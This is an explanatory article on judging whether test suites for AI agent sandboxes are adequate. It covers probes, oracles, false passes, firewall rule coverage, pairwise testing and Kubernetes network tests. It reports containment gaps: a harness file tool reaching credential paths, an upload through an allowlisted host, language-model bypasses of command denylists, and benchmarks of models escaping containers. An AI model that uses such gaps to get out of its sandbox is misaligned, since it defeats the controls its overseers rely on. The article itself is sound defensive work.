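# How to tell whether a test suite for AI agent containment is adequate

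## What a containment test suite is and when it counts as adequate

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run shell commands, edit files, install packages and send requests over the network. It often works for hours without anyone watching. Engineers run agents inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that limits the files, network, privileges and credentials an agent can use. A *containment suite* is the set of tests they use to check that the sandbox enforces these limits. Most of these tests attempt something the sandbox should block, such as reaching an outside website, and pass if the attempt fails.

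When the whole suite passes, the sandbox may be secure, or it may have a hole that the tests are too weak to detect. Software engineers have studied the second possibility since the 1970s under the name *test adequacy*. AI agent developers have given it less attention. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that they rely mainly on conventional regression tests, which check that working features keep working, and test for boundary violations much less systematically.

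### What a sandbox is made of

A *safeguard* is any sandbox mechanism that blocks something. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, a set of tools from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), sorts the limits by the tools a model has, its separation from the host machine, and its access to the network. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends more concrete limits: a restricted view of the filesystem, bounded network access, controlled environment variables, and no credentials without an explicit grant.

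Suppose a company runs a coding agent on its own servers, in a container with six safeguards:

1. A default-deny outbound rule. The firewall rejects every network connection from the sandbox except connections to a proxy.
2. A proxy with allowed hosts. This relay sits outside the sandbox, forwards requests to a few named hosts (a package registry, the company's code host, the model provider) and turns down the rest.
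3. Read-only mounts outside the workspace. The agent can write in its working directory and can only read the other directories it sees.
4. An unprivileged user. The agent's commands run under an ordinary account and not as root, the administrator account that can override most file permissions.
5. A system-call filter. Programs ask the operating system's kernel for services through system calls, and the filter rejects calls for which a coding agent has no use, such as mounting a filesystem.
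6. No credentials in the environment. The environment variables, named settings that a process inherits from the program that started it, contain no keys or tokens.

Commercial products have much the same parts. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a coding agent that can write only inside its workspace and has no network access by default, and a desktop agent whose credentials stay in the host's keychain, outside its virtual machine. The standard components, including system-call filters, held up across these products, but a proxy that Anthropic's engineers had written themselves failed.

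One would expect more trouble from the rules and host lists that each company writes for itself than from a kernel feature that has survived years of attack. A containment test suite is meant to find mistakes in those rules and lists. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumes an honest policy author and does not address mistakes in the policy itself.

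### Probes, expected results and the oracle

A *probe* is one test action together with the result it should have. The *oracle* is whatever decides, from the observed result, whether the test passed or failed. Often it is a single line of script that checks whether a command returned an error. The company's suite has twelve probes:

| No. | Action | Expected result | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
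| 1 | Connect directly to an outside host on port 443 | Refusal | Outbound rule |
| 2 | Connect directly to the same host on port 80 | Refusal | Outbound rule |
| 3 | Ask the proxy for a host that is not on the list | Refusal | Proxy |
| 4 | Ask the proxy for the package registry | Success | Proxy |
| 5 | Create a file in a system directory | Refusal | Read-only mounts |
| 6 | Change a file in a shared data directory | Refusal | Read-only mounts |
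| 7 | Create a file in the workspace | Success | Read-only mounts |
| 8 | Look up the current user | Not root | Unprivileged user |
| 9 | Open a file that only root may read | Refusal | Unprivileged user |
| 10 | Mount a filesystem | Refusal | System-call filter |
| 11 | Search the environment for variables with names like "API_KEY" | None | No credentials |
| 12 | Ask the code host for a private repository without supplying a login | Refusal | No credentials |

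The suite includes probes 4 and 7, which should succeed, because a sandbox with a dead network connection would pass probes 1 to 3 even without a firewall. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents, similarly has an isolation suite that confirms both that the agent cannot access a planted marker file and that the agent still works.

All twelve probes pass, and the company would like to conclude that its agent is contained.

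Test results depend heavily on what the oracle counts as a refusal, because a command can have no effect for many reasons. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) reports a run of 94 commands that a sandbox should have denied. The tool or shell layer refused 57 of them with a genuine denial message, an approval step refused 4, and the agent itself declined 5. Another 10 could not run in that installation, 11 ran without any effect, 2 were inconclusive, and 5 ran and had an effect. An oracle that checked only for harmful effects would have passed all but the last 5. Of those 89 passes, only 61 were refusals by a safeguard, and the other 28 are no evidence about the sandbox either way. Excluding those 28 raises the failure rate from 5 in 94 (5.3%) to 5 in 66 (7.6%).

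Each of the twelve probes is a script that makes the same attempt in the same way every time, with its expected result fixed in advance. Another kind of test puts an AI agent in the sandbox and asks it to get out. Rashidi's survey includes an example of each. SandboxEval checks a test harness for data leaks, unauthorized file changes and unwanted network access, while SandboxEscapeBench plants known kinds of weakness in containers and measures whether models can find and exploit them. A trial with an agent measures the agent and the sandbox together, so if the agent stays inside, the sandbox may have held, or the agent may have lacked the skill or declined to try. A scripted probe's result is easier to interpret because it doesn't depend on an agent's skill, but the probe tests only what its author thought of.

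### False passes and false alarms

A test can give a wrong result in two ways. A *false pass* is a test that passes even though the safeguard it checks is weakened or absent. A *false alarm* is a test that fails even though the safeguard is fine, for instance because the script checks for the words "connection refused" and a new version of the firewall sends a different message.

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, give the formal counterparts. An oracle, which decides whether a program passes a test, is *complete* if it passes the program whenever the program behaves on that test as the specification requires. It is *sound* if it passes the program only when the program behaves that way. Incomplete oracles raise false alarms, and unsound ones give false passes. They point out that an earlier formal framework required only completeness, a requirement that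 an oracle that passes everything would meet. Similarly, if a containment suite has only ever run on a correctly configured sandbox, nothing in its record distinguishes it from a script that always prints "pass".

A test suite with a sound oracle can still produce false passes. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) describes a benchmark for coding agents in which the experiment starts only after five probes have passed. One probe checked whether the agent could read the directories holding credentials. It tried through the shell and through a process started from a program, and the sandbox correctly blocked both attempts, so the probe passed. But the agent also had a file-reading tool that ran in the surrounding harness, outside the sandbox, and no rule restricted which paths that tool could open. The oracle was right about every attempt it judged, but people wrongly concluded from the result that the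 agent could not read those directories.

Hickey reviewed 278 transcripts from one part of the project and found no case in which an agent had pointed the tool at a protected path. The hole apparently did no harm there, but that was because of luck or because the agents weren't inclined to use it, not because of the probe.

In containment testing, a false pass is much worse than a false alarm. A false alarm stops a launch, so someone spends an afternoon investigating and fixes the faulty test. Too many false alarms can lead people to ignore them, but a false pass gives no sign that anything is wrong. It can also lead people to watch the agent less, because a good sandbox is meant to reduce the need for supervision. Anthropic says that a tight perimeter allows a team to relax its oversight, and that the sandbox in its coding agent cut the number of permission prompts by 84%. If a company reduces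 oversight on the basis of false passes, it has removed the human check in reliance on a safeguard it doesn't have.

### When a suite counts as adequate

In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) gave the first rigorous answer to what a test suite needs in order to justify confidence. They looked for a criterion, a rule saying what tests must exercise, that would guarantee a program has no errors if it passes any suite satisfying the rule. They required the criterion to be *reliable*, meaning that the program passes either all the suites that satisfy it or none of them. They also required it to be *valid*, meaning that for every error in the program, at least one suite that satisfies the criterion can reveal that error.

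If a criterion is both valid and reliable, a suite that satisfies it and passes shows that no error remains. If an error did remain, then by validity another suite satisfying the criterion would fail. By reliability, the two suites must give the same result, so the first could not have passed.

The theorem is correct but nearly unusable, because someone has to show that the criterion has both properties. *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a 1997 survey by Zhu, Hall and May, recounts what followed. Howden proved within a year that no computable criterion has both properties for all programs. Weyuker and Ostrand then noticed that, for any given program, a criterion always has at least one of them. This offers little assurance, because a criterion is perfectly reliable even if none of the suites that satisfy it can reveal the program's errors, since all those suites pass. For example,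 if a firewall has a hole at some other port, every suite built to the rule "try one outside website on the usual web port" will pass, so the consistent results don't show that the firewall is secure.

Weyuker (1986), in *Axiomatizing software test data adequacy*, proposed axioms that any adequacy criterion must satisfy, whatever it measures. Some are close to common sense, such as that an empty suite is never adequate and that adding tests to an adequate suite cannot make it inadequate. Less obviously, two programs that behave identically may need different tests because they work differently inside, and tests that are adequate for each part of a program may be inadequate for the whole. Of five criteria that researchers had proposed by then, only two satisfied all the axioms. Zweben and Gourlay (1989) criticized the list in the same journal, in *Comments, with reply, on "Axiomatizing software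 test data adequacy" by E.J. Weyuker*.

The axioms still rule out some bad practices. "Twelve probes are enough" cannot be an adequacy criterion, because it doesn't depend on how the sandbox works. A container with no network interface and one behind a firewall with forty rules may behave identically today, but any of the forty rules could contain a mistake. Testing each safeguard by itself is not enough either. In Hickey's project, the shell restrictions worked, but there was a gap between the shell and the harness.

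A finite test suite cannot prove containment, whatever criterion it meets. For any attempt the suite leaves out, there could be a sandbox that blocks every other attempt but lets that one through, and that sandbox would pass the suite. Testing every possible attempt is impractical. For the outbound rule alone, a direct connection can go to any of about 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses on any of 65,535 ports, which makes about 280 trillion combinations. Trying them all at a thousand per second would take almost nine thousand years, and that leaves out IPv6 addresses, other protocols and anything that depends on the order of actions.

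A test suite can only be adequate relative to some criterion, such as a list of weaknesses the sandbox might have. The suite is adequate for that list if every test passes on the correctly configured sandbox (the *reference sandbox*) and, for each weakness, at least one test fails on a copy of the sandbox with that weakness. In mutation testing, which uses this idea, the tester creates these weak copies on purpose. Coverage criteria are less demanding and require only that the tests exercise each part of the system. Zhu and colleagues note that any such criterion can serve as a stopping rule (adequate or not) or as a measurement between 0 and 1, and that a threshold converts the measurement into a rule.

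The relative definition limits the scope of what anyone may claim. *DreamBench-SWE* passed three isolation tests out of three, and its documentation states that these tests concern files and that the container has a network connection. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) gives a general rule for such limits, which is that a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest evidence it needs. The company's claim needs all six safeguards, and the evidence for one of them, the system-call filter, is a single probe.

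The reference sandbox can also be wrong. Data once left Anthropic's desktop agent when the agent used an attacker's key to upload files to a host that the allowlist was meant to permit. A suite that compared the sandbox with its intended configuration would have passed.

### Four conditions for noticing a weakness

A test fails on a weak sandbox only if four events occur in order, a chain that researchers worked out for faults in ordinary programs. The test must *reach* the fault. The fault must then put the system into an incorrect state, which is called *infection*. The incorrect state must *propagate* to some output or final state. Finally, the oracle must check the part that is wrong, so that the test can *reveal* it.

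*Ripples of a Mutation* (Du, Palepu and Jones, 2024) illustrates the last link with a subscription account. A fault in the program cancels the customer's membership just after a successful payment. The test makes the payment, checks that it went through and that the balance is zero, and passes because it never checks the membership. The paper also traces more than 1.1 million test runs on programs from ten open-source projects, with faults planted in them. Depending on the project, 64.3% to 94.1% of the runs that executed a fault reached an incorrect state, and 84.9% to 92.6% of those incorrect states lasted to the end of the test. The tests often passed anyway. Between 18.5% and 89.4% of the faults that escaped all the tests had left traces that a more thorough check could have caught. These were ordinary programs, not sandboxes, so the percentages may not carry over, but they are a good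 reason to suspect the oracle early.

The same chain applies to the company's firewall. Suppose an engineer debugging a build adds an exception that lets the sandbox connect directly to any host on port 8443, and forgets to remove it. Probes 1 and 2 try ports 443 and 80, which the exception doesn't cover. The firewall correctly rejects both attempts, so both probes pass without ever reaching the fault.

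The company adds a probe for port 8443 and, for convenience, aims it at the proxy, the one address everybody knows. This connection matches the exception, but the correct rule also allows connections to the proxy. The firewall therefore makes the same decision it would have made without the fault, so the probe reaches the fault without causing an infection.

Next the tester aims the probe at an outside host. Now the firewall lets through a packet that it should have rejected, and its state is wrong. The host happens to run nothing on port 8443, however, and never answers. The connection fails, just as it would in the reference sandbox, and the probe passes. (There is a small difference: the correct rule rejects the attempt at once, while here it takes some seconds to time out. An oracle that only asks whether the connection failed will not pick that up.)

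If the host does answer, the connection opens and data comes back, so the effect has now propagated to something a tester can see. The oracle can still miss it if it searches the proxy's log for forbidden hosts, which is a natural way to check network rules, because a direct connection bypasses the proxy and leaves no entry in its log. Only an oracle that checks the connection itself will mark this test as failed.

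The original twelve probes miss the exception at the first link, and they would also miss defects at later links. If someone made the system directory's mount writable, probe 5 would still pass, because an ordinary account isn't allowed to create files there anyway. If the system-call filter were removed, probe 10 would still pass, because mounting a filesystem takes privileges the account lacks. A sandbox with all three defects would get the same twelve passes as the correct one. The company has so far run the probes on only one sandbox. To learn how much the passes show, it has to find out which sandboxes make the probes fail.

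## Listing the safeguards and measuring which ones the tests exercise

"The agent cannot reach the internet" is a sensible aim for a sandbox, but nobody can test it as it stands. A probe is one attempt by one process, and the sentence leaves open which process, what it sends and where. For outbound traffic, a tester has at least five choices to make:

- Process. The agent can run a shell command, install a package whose setup script runs commands of its own, or call a tool that the surrounding harness starts.
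- Protocol. Most programs use TCP, which opens a connection, or UDP, which sends packets without one. ICMP carries diagnostic messages such as pings.
- Address family. Many machines have both an IPv4 and an IPv6 address, and traffic can use either.
- Naming. A program can give a numeric address, or a host name that it first has to look up. An attempt by name can fail at the lookup, before any packet leaves for the destination.
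- Destination. "The internet" suggests outside websites, but the company also wants to keep the agent away from other machines on its own network and from the host machine that runs the container.

Settling all five gives a statement that a script can check, such as "when a shell command opens a TCP connection over IPv4 to the numeric address of an outside host, the connection fails". There are 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, and the company's aim implies that the attempt should fail in each. The only direct connection the company allows is to its proxy, which is not one of the three destinations.

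The other safeguards need to be broken down in the same way. For example, "read-only outside the workspace" becomes a set of statements about whether each kind of process can create, change, delete or rename files in each directory the agent can see.

It is best to write these statements from the aim, before reading the configuration, because a tester who starts with the configuration will tend to think of the same things its author did. *Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (2026) provides some evidence for this from small programming tasks. It measures how much of the written task description a set of tests covers, regardless of the program's internal structure. Sets that covered more of the description found more faults, even among sets of equal size. But the benefit was modest. In sets of three tests, going from no coverage to full coverage raised the chance of detecting a fault by 7 or 9 percentage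 points, depending on which language model computed the measure. The difference vanished in larger sets, which caught most faults anyway.

### The safeguard table

Once the statements exist, the tester can put them in a table and note which probes check each one. For the company's original twelve probes, a shortened version looks like this:

| Safeguard | Statement | Probes | Not tried |
|---|---|---|---|
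| Outbound rule | Direct TCP over IPv4 to outside hosts fails | 1, 2 | Install scripts, harness tools |
| Outbound rule | Direct TCP over IPv6 to outside hosts fails | None | Everything |
| Outbound rule | Direct UDP and ICMP to outside hosts fail | None | Everything |
| Outbound rule | Direct traffic to the company network and the host machine fails | None | Everything |
| Proxy | Requests for unlisted hosts fail | 3 | All unlisted hosts but one |
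| Proxy | Requests for listed hosts succeed | 4 | The other listed hosts |
| Read-only mounts | Changes outside the workspace fail | 5, 6 | Deleting, renaming |
| Read-only mounts | Changes in the workspace succeed | 7 | Deleting, renaming |
| Unprivileged user | Commands run under an ordinary account | 8, 9 | Harness tools |
| System-call filter | Every call the filter should reject fails | 10 | All calls but one |
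| No credentials | The environment holds no keys | 11 | Keys under unusual names |
| No credentials | The code host refuses access to private repositories | 12 | Other services |

Three rows have no probe, and all three belong to the outbound rule, which had looked well tested because it had two probes. (For anyone starting from nothing, SandboxEval's checks of a test harness make a reasonable first list of probes.)

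Writing the table can also reveal an aim that no safeguard serves. The company presumably doesn't want its agent to find a key in a file, but none of the six safeguards stops an employee from leaving one in the shared data directory, which the agent can read. The first column of that row would be empty, and the remedy is to change the sandbox before anyone writes a probe.

The table also sets how many probes should run. *Silent Success* (Jeon, 2026) describes a release gate (an automatic check that a new version of a program must pass) that reported a pass in 48 seconds. Because a database was not ready, one part of the gate had run neither of its two checks and another had run only six of its eight. The gate counted violations only among the checks that had produced a result, so a check that never ran could not count against the release. This went on for about two weeks.

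Jeon fixed this by comparing the number of checks that ran with the number that should have run, and by adding a third verdict, "unable to determine", which fails the release. The build immediately failed on the same six of eight checks that it had been passing. Jeon took the expected number from the check definitions, so it rises whenever someone adds a check. A containment suite can take its expected number from the safeguard table in the same way.

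### Coverage of code and of rules

A row with one probe may still be badly tested, and testers can measure this in several ways. The oldest is *code coverage*, the share of a program's lines or branches that the tests run. It is worth measuring for an enforcement program that the company wrote itself, such as a custom proxy. For example, it can reveal that the lines that handle malformed requests are untested.

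Line coverage is much less useful for a firewall. The firewall program reads its rules as data, and it runs largely the same lines whether it has three rules or forty, and whether those rules are right or wrong. A suite could execute every line of the program without testing most of the company's rules.

Even for custom code, running a line is a weak test of it. *Use mutation testing to find the bugs your tests don't catch*, an article by the security firm Trail of Bits, describes a function that accepts deposits of at least 1 ether, a unit of cryptocurrency. One test checks that the function accepts 2 ether, and another checks that it refuses a tiny fraction of an ether. Together the tests run every line and both branches, but both would still pass if someone changed the minimum to 2 ether by mistake. Tests of a proxy's upload size limit would miss the same kind of mistake if they tried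 only a very small upload and a very large one.

*Rule coverage* measures how many of a policy's rules a test suite exercises, instead of how many lines of the program that applies them. *Defining and Measuring Policy Coverage in Testing Access Control Policies* (Martin, Xie and Yu, 2006) develops the idea for policies that decide who may access what, and *Systematic structural testing of firewall policies* (Hwang, Xie and colleagues, 2008) does so for firewalls. A firewall rule consists of a decision and a condition made up of several clauses, such as "the protocol is TCP" and "the destination port is 443". Hwang and colleagues defined coverage for rules, for whole conditions (which they call predicates) and for single clauses. A suite covers a rule when some packet triggers it. Covering a condition or a clause also requires packets for which it is false.

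Finding those packets takes some work, because firewalls commonly check their rules in order and apply the first one that matches. A packet written to match the fifth rule may therefore trigger the second instead. To address this, Hwang and colleagues compared three ways of generating packets: at random, by solving for each rule alone, and by solving for several rules together.

Suppose the company's firewall has three rules for outbound traffic:

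1. Allow TCP connections to the proxy.
2. Reject all other TCP connections.
3. Drop everything else.

Probe 4 goes through the proxy and triggers rule 1, while probes 1 and 2 trigger rule 2. No probe triggers rule 3, so rule coverage is two out of three. The company adds a thirteenth probe, which sends a UDP request from the shell to an outside server that would normally answer. Rule 3 drops the request, so the probe passes and rule coverage rises to three out of three.

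However, none of the thirteen probes has sent an IPv6 packet. Traditional Linux firewall tools keep IPv4 and IPv6 rules in separate lists, so an engineer who writes only IPv4 rules leaves the IPv6 list empty. By default, Linux lets traffic through when the list is empty. The sandbox might then be able to reach every outside host with an IPv6 address, even though all the probes pass and rule coverage is 100%. Rule coverage counts only rules that exist, so the missing rules don't lower it.

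Rule coverage is more useful for finding a rule that should not be there. The firewall has four rules, including the forgotten exception for port 8443, and the thirteen probes trigger all but that exception. To cover it, the tester has to read it and will probably ask why it exists.

Missing rules are the more worrying fault, and they seem to be common. Rashidi reports on ShellSieve, a study of 1,709 denylists (lists of commands an agent may not run) from GitHub. A language model proposed ways around the lists, and the researchers checked the proposals by running them in a sandbox. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists proved fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. A tester could confirm that every command on such a list is blocked and report full rule coverage, even though an agent could still get around the list.

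### Partitions and pairs

To find missing rules, the tester has to start from the possible traffic, not from the policy. *Input partitioning* divides the possible inputs into classes whose members the sandbox should treat alike, and tests at least one member of each class. The five lists of options for outbound traffic are such partitions. They include IPv6 because outbound traffic can use it, whether or not the firewall has a rule for it.

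The cheapest version uses every option at least once. Three tests are enough for this, because no list has more than three options:

- TCP over IPv4 from the shell to an outside host, by number
- UDP over IPv6 from an install script to the company network, by name
- ICMP over IPv4 from a harness tool to the host machine, by number

An empty IPv6 list in the firewall would make the second test fail, provided the target normally answers over IPv6. If the firewall blocked UDP over IPv6 but allowed TCP over IPv6, all three tests would pass. Partitioning can also miss a fault when the firewall treats members of the same class differently. For example, a tester who treats all ports other than the proxy's as one class and tests only port 80 will miss the exception at 8443.

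*Pairwise testing* fixes the problem with combinations in part. It requires every option to appear together with every option from each of the other lists. The five lists give 67 such pairs. The suite needs at least nine tests, since the three protocols and three destinations alone make nine pairs, and a single test can contain only one of them. Nine are in fact enough:

| Test | Protocol | Destination | Process | Address family | Naming |
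|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | TCP | Outside host | Shell | IPv4 | Number |
| B | TCP | Company network | Install script | IPv6 | Number |
| C | TCP | Host machine | Harness tool | IPv6 | Name |
| D | UDP | Outside host | Install script | IPv6 | Name |
| E | UDP | Company network | Harness tool | IPv4 | Number |
| F | UDP | Host machine | Shell | IPv4 | Name |
| G | ICMP | Outside host | Harness tool | IPv4 | Name |
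| H | ICMP | Company network | Shell | IPv6 | Name |
| I | ICMP | Host machine | Install script | IPv4 | Number |

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, from the US standards institute NIST, explains that the same count can be used to measure a suite that wasn't designed with it in mind. The company's suite has complete rule coverage, but only probes 1, 2 and 13 attempt direct outbound traffic. If all three use numeric addresses, they cover 14 of the 67 pairs, or 21%, and 2 of the 108 full combinations.

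The case for testing combinations of no more than two factors rests on NIST studies from 1999 to 2004. In these studies, one or two factors caused most software failures, and progressively fewer failures needed three, four or more. All or nearly all involved at most six. NIST gives the example of a two-factor fault that appears only when the altitude is 0 and the volume is below 2.2.

The nine tests can miss a fault that appears only when three particular options are combined. Suppose an engineer fixes a failing download by allowing TCP over IPv6 to outside hosts. In the table, only test A sends TCP to an outside host, and it uses IPv4. Only test D sends IPv6 traffic to an outside host, and it uses UDP. Tests B and C use TCP over IPv6 but have other destinations, so all nine tests still pass. The nine tests cover 90 of the 171 possible combinations of three options, and covering all 171 takes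 27 tests.

NIST's figures also come from failures of ordinary software, where a rare combination of inputs does little harm because it seldom occurs. An agent blocked on one route may try others, so a combination that ordinary programs never use could still come up. *Combinatorial Coverage as an Estimator of Residual Risk after Testing* treats untested combinations as the part of the input space where nobody has shown the system to be correct. That seems the safer way to read the coverage number for a sandbox. NIST describes tests of all combinations of four to six factors as "effectively exhaustive", and with five factors, testing all five-way combinations means testing all 108.

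### How Kubernetes rebuilt its network tests

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running containers on many machines, shows what it takes to test a full table of connections. It groups containers into *pods* and pods into *namespaces*, and a *NetworkPolicy* specifies which connections a pod may accept or open. Kubernetes leaves enforcement to network plugins from various vendors, and the project has a test suite to check that the plugins enforce policies correctly.

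In 2020 that suite had 25 tests and took between half an hour and an hour to run. According to *KEP-1611* (2020), the Kubernetes proposal to replace the suite, each test checked a few connections that its author had picked, and none checked all the connections among the pods before and after applying a policy. Only 4 of the 25 first confirmed that the pods could reach each other without a policy. In the others, a blocked connection could have meant either that the policy worked or that the network was already broken.

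One test was supposed to show that a server accepts traffic only from a particular namespace, but a plugin that let in traffic from every other namespace would have passed it.

The new design uses nine pods, three in each of three namespaces. Every pod tries to connect to every pod, including itself, which makes 81 connection attempts. The first round runs without any policy, and all 81 should succeed. The test then applies a policy, repeats the 81 attempts and compares the results with a table of expected results. According to the proposal, the 81 checks finish within 30 seconds, which is about as long as one old test took to run up to five checks.

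A full table also catches mistakes that are easy to make when writing a policy. The proposal shows two policies whose text differs by little more than a bracket and a comma. One admits pods that have a certain label *and* are in a certain namespace, and the other admits pods that meet either condition. Suppose the policy protects a pod in namespace x, and the conditions are the label "b" and the namespace y. The first policy admits only y/b, while the second admits x/b, y/a, y/b and y/c. A test that tries only y/b gives the same result for both policies, but their full tables differ in three places.

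Kubernetes' *Defining Network Policy Conformance for Container Network Interface (CNI) providers* (2021), a blog post on the finished work, describes a fault that the tests caught early on. In one test, all 81 connections should have worked, but with a plugin called OVN Kubernetes, all 27 connections from namespace x failed. Certain policies had changed the plugin's internal state, and it kept blocking traffic even after they were deleted. This fault blocked too much, the opposite of a containment failure, but a wrongly open connection would have shown up the same way.

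The rebuilt suite covered about 30 common scenarios, but according to the post, the number of possible scenarios is practically infinite. A contributor, Matt Fenwick, then wrote Cyclonus, which generates policies automatically and tests each against a similar table. The run in the post has 112 cases and tries each connection over TCP and UDP on two ports. Cyclonus found problems in almost every plugin the project had tested by then. If the developers of network plugins make such mistakes, a company that writes its own firewall list probably does too.

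The tables still omit cases that the proposal mentions, including pods that share the host machine's network, pods on different machines and subnets, and changes over time, such as whether a running pod obeys a new policy. For a newer policy interface, Kubernetes claims only that its conformance tests cover the majority of the core features.

The speed matters most for the company. If 81 checks take half a minute, 108 scripted attempts shouldn't take much longer, so there is little reason to run only nine. Pairwise testing becomes worthwhile when the lists grow. Adding six classes of port and three container images would raise the number of combinations from 108 to 1,944. The tester might then run the pairs on every change and the full table once a week.

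### Does higher coverage mean better tests?

All these measures are easy to turn into targets, but a suite with 90% coverage does not necessarily find more faults than one with 60%. The best-known evidence for this is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). Inozemtseva and Holmes took five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines, and built suites by drawing at random from the developers' tests. This gave them 31,000 suites, with 1,000 of each size from 3 tests to as many as 3,000. They measured three kinds of code coverage for each suite. To measure fault detection, they made copies of the programs with one small deliberate change each, called mutants, and counted how many each suite caught.

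When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared test suites of the same size, they found only a low to moderate correlation between a suite's coverage and the share of all mutants it caught. They controlled for size because larger suites have higher coverage and also catch more mutants. Without that control, the rank correlation was between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 would mean that coverage and detection rank the suites identically. With it, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero for one program, Joda Time, and from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size, for another, Apache POI. Stricter kinds of coverage did no better than line coverage.

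They also measured the share of mutants each suite caught, counting only mutants in code the suite had run. For the database program HSQLDB, this share fell as coverage rose, even with suites of all sizes pooled. The suites with higher coverage contained tests that ran a lot of code but checked little of it.

The researchers acknowledge limits to their study. They treated every mutant that the developers' full suite missed as harmless, which removed up to 35% of the mutants in one program. Few of their suites reached very high coverage, the only level at which some earlier work had found a connection.

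Six years later, Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, including Holmes, objected to the method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (2020). Their first objection is that developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, not to reach a set number such as 30, so random suites of a fixed size don't resemble anything developers produce. Their second is that size and coverage are so closely linked that holding one constant necessarily weakens the other's correlation with fault detection. The drop therefore doesn't show that size was the real cause.

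A third objection concerns studies that ask whether a suite detects one particular real fault. The answer is yes or no, and a correlation with a yes-or-no result has a ceiling well below 1. If a pool has N tests, of which K detect the fault, a random suite of n tests detects it with probability

p = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For one fault in their data, 23 of 6,068 tests detect it. A random tenth of the pool then detects it with probability 0.91, and at that level even a perfect relationship would give a correlation of only about 0.56. Researchers would read this as moderate. The argument is correct, but it applies mainly to a later study of real faults by Papadakis and colleagues. Inozemtseva and Holmes measured a share of mutants, which isn't a yes-or-no result, so only the first two objections affect them directly.

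Chen and colleagues proposed a different comparison. For each of 231 real faults, they built a suite by adding only tests that increased coverage, and compared it with random suites of the same size. The suites built for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. But soon no remaining test increased coverage, and after that the best way to continue was to add tests that caught more mutants. When they removed tests from suites that detected a fault, without reducing coverage, many of the suites no longer detected it.

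So the two papers' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Coverage is useful for choosing which test to write next, but it is a poor measure of whether the finished suite is strong. This fits the firewall results, in which Hwang and colleagues found that packet sets with higher coverage detected more of the faults they had injected. Size alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because smaller sets with the same coverage detected about as many faults.

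Later evidence is also mixed. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) summarizes two studies by Kochhar and colleagues. In the first, coverage correlated moderately with fault detection in one large system and strongly in another. The second compared 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant link between a project's coverage and the number of bugs users reported after release.

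*Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) repeated the analysis with 101,123 tests written by 11 language models. Among suites from the same model, coverage barely predicted effectiveness, with correlations typically below 0.2. When models were compared with each other, the ones whose tests covered more branches also tended to find more real bugs, with a correlation of 0.86, though this rests on only 13 data points. Unlike in the earlier studies, the number of tests made little difference.

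Their most relevant result for containment comes from tests that a model wrote after reading code that already had a bug. Coverage was then only weakly related to finding the bug, in every comparison of the suites. The models often mistook the faulty behavior for the intended one and wrote tests that required it. In one case, a function treated two pieces of text as different when it should have treated them as equal, and the model wrote a test that passed only if the function made this mistake.

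The same can happen when someone generates probes from a running sandbox. If the firewall has the forgotten exception for port 8443, a script that records current behavior will list "port 8443: success" as an expected result. The suite will have excellent coverage, but it will report a failure if anyone removes the exception. The expected results need to come from the statements in the safeguard table.

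Low coverage is therefore more informative than high coverage. If no probe sends IPv6 traffic, the suite cannot detect a fault that affects only IPv6, however good its oracle is, and the company knows to add a probe that does. High coverage shows that the probes reached the parts somebody chose to count, but reaching a part is only the first of the four conditions for detecting a weakness.

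## Checking that the tests would notice a breach

The company's probe 1 uses curl, a command-line program for web requests, to contact an outside host. Suppose an engineer removes curl while slimming down the container image. The shell returns an error because it can't find curl, the test script counts the error as a refused connection, and the probe passes. The probe will still pass if someone later deletes the firewall rule.

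Many other faults have the same effect. The host name may not resolve, the outside host may be down, the container may have lost its network connection, or the script may contain a mistyped address. An AI agent acting as the tester may also not attempt the breach. A containment test passes when an attempt fails, so a broken setup will usually make it pass. An ordinary test checks for a specific result, such as the total of an invoice, which a broken setup will hardly ever produce by accident.

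### The oracle problem

Weyuker (1982), in *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*, pointed out that testers routinely assume they have an oracle when they don't. Weyuker called a program non-testable if no oracle exists for it or if checking its output is too difficult in practice. Many scientific programs are non-testable because people write them to find answers nobody knows yet.

*The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) covers 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. It concludes that researchers had paid much less attention to checking results automatically than to other parts of test automation, such as generating inputs. Of these publications, 76 concern *implicit* oracles, which need no specification because they look for behavior that is almost always wrong, such as a crash. A tester can feed random input to a program and count every crash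 as a fault. But in a carelessly written containment test, a crash counts as a pass because the forbidden action didn't succeed.

Unlike in the problem Weyuker described, the company knows the right result for every row of its safeguard table. But its script can't detect that result, because a refusal by the firewall and a missing program both look like an error. Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function, which returns true or false for some observations and no verdict for the rest. The company's script always returns pass or fail, even when a program is missing.

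### SandboxEval and the meaning of "Denied"

*SandboxEval* (Rabin, Hostetler and colleagues, 2025) describes 51 tests for Linux sandboxes that run code written by language models. The team first asked three versions of Code Llama, a language model for programming, to write the tests. On average, only 16% of the output was valid code, or 40% after the team removed the explanations around it. Most of the valid scripts still couldn't run without edits, often because of missing imports or placeholder arguments, so the team wrote all 51 tests by hand.

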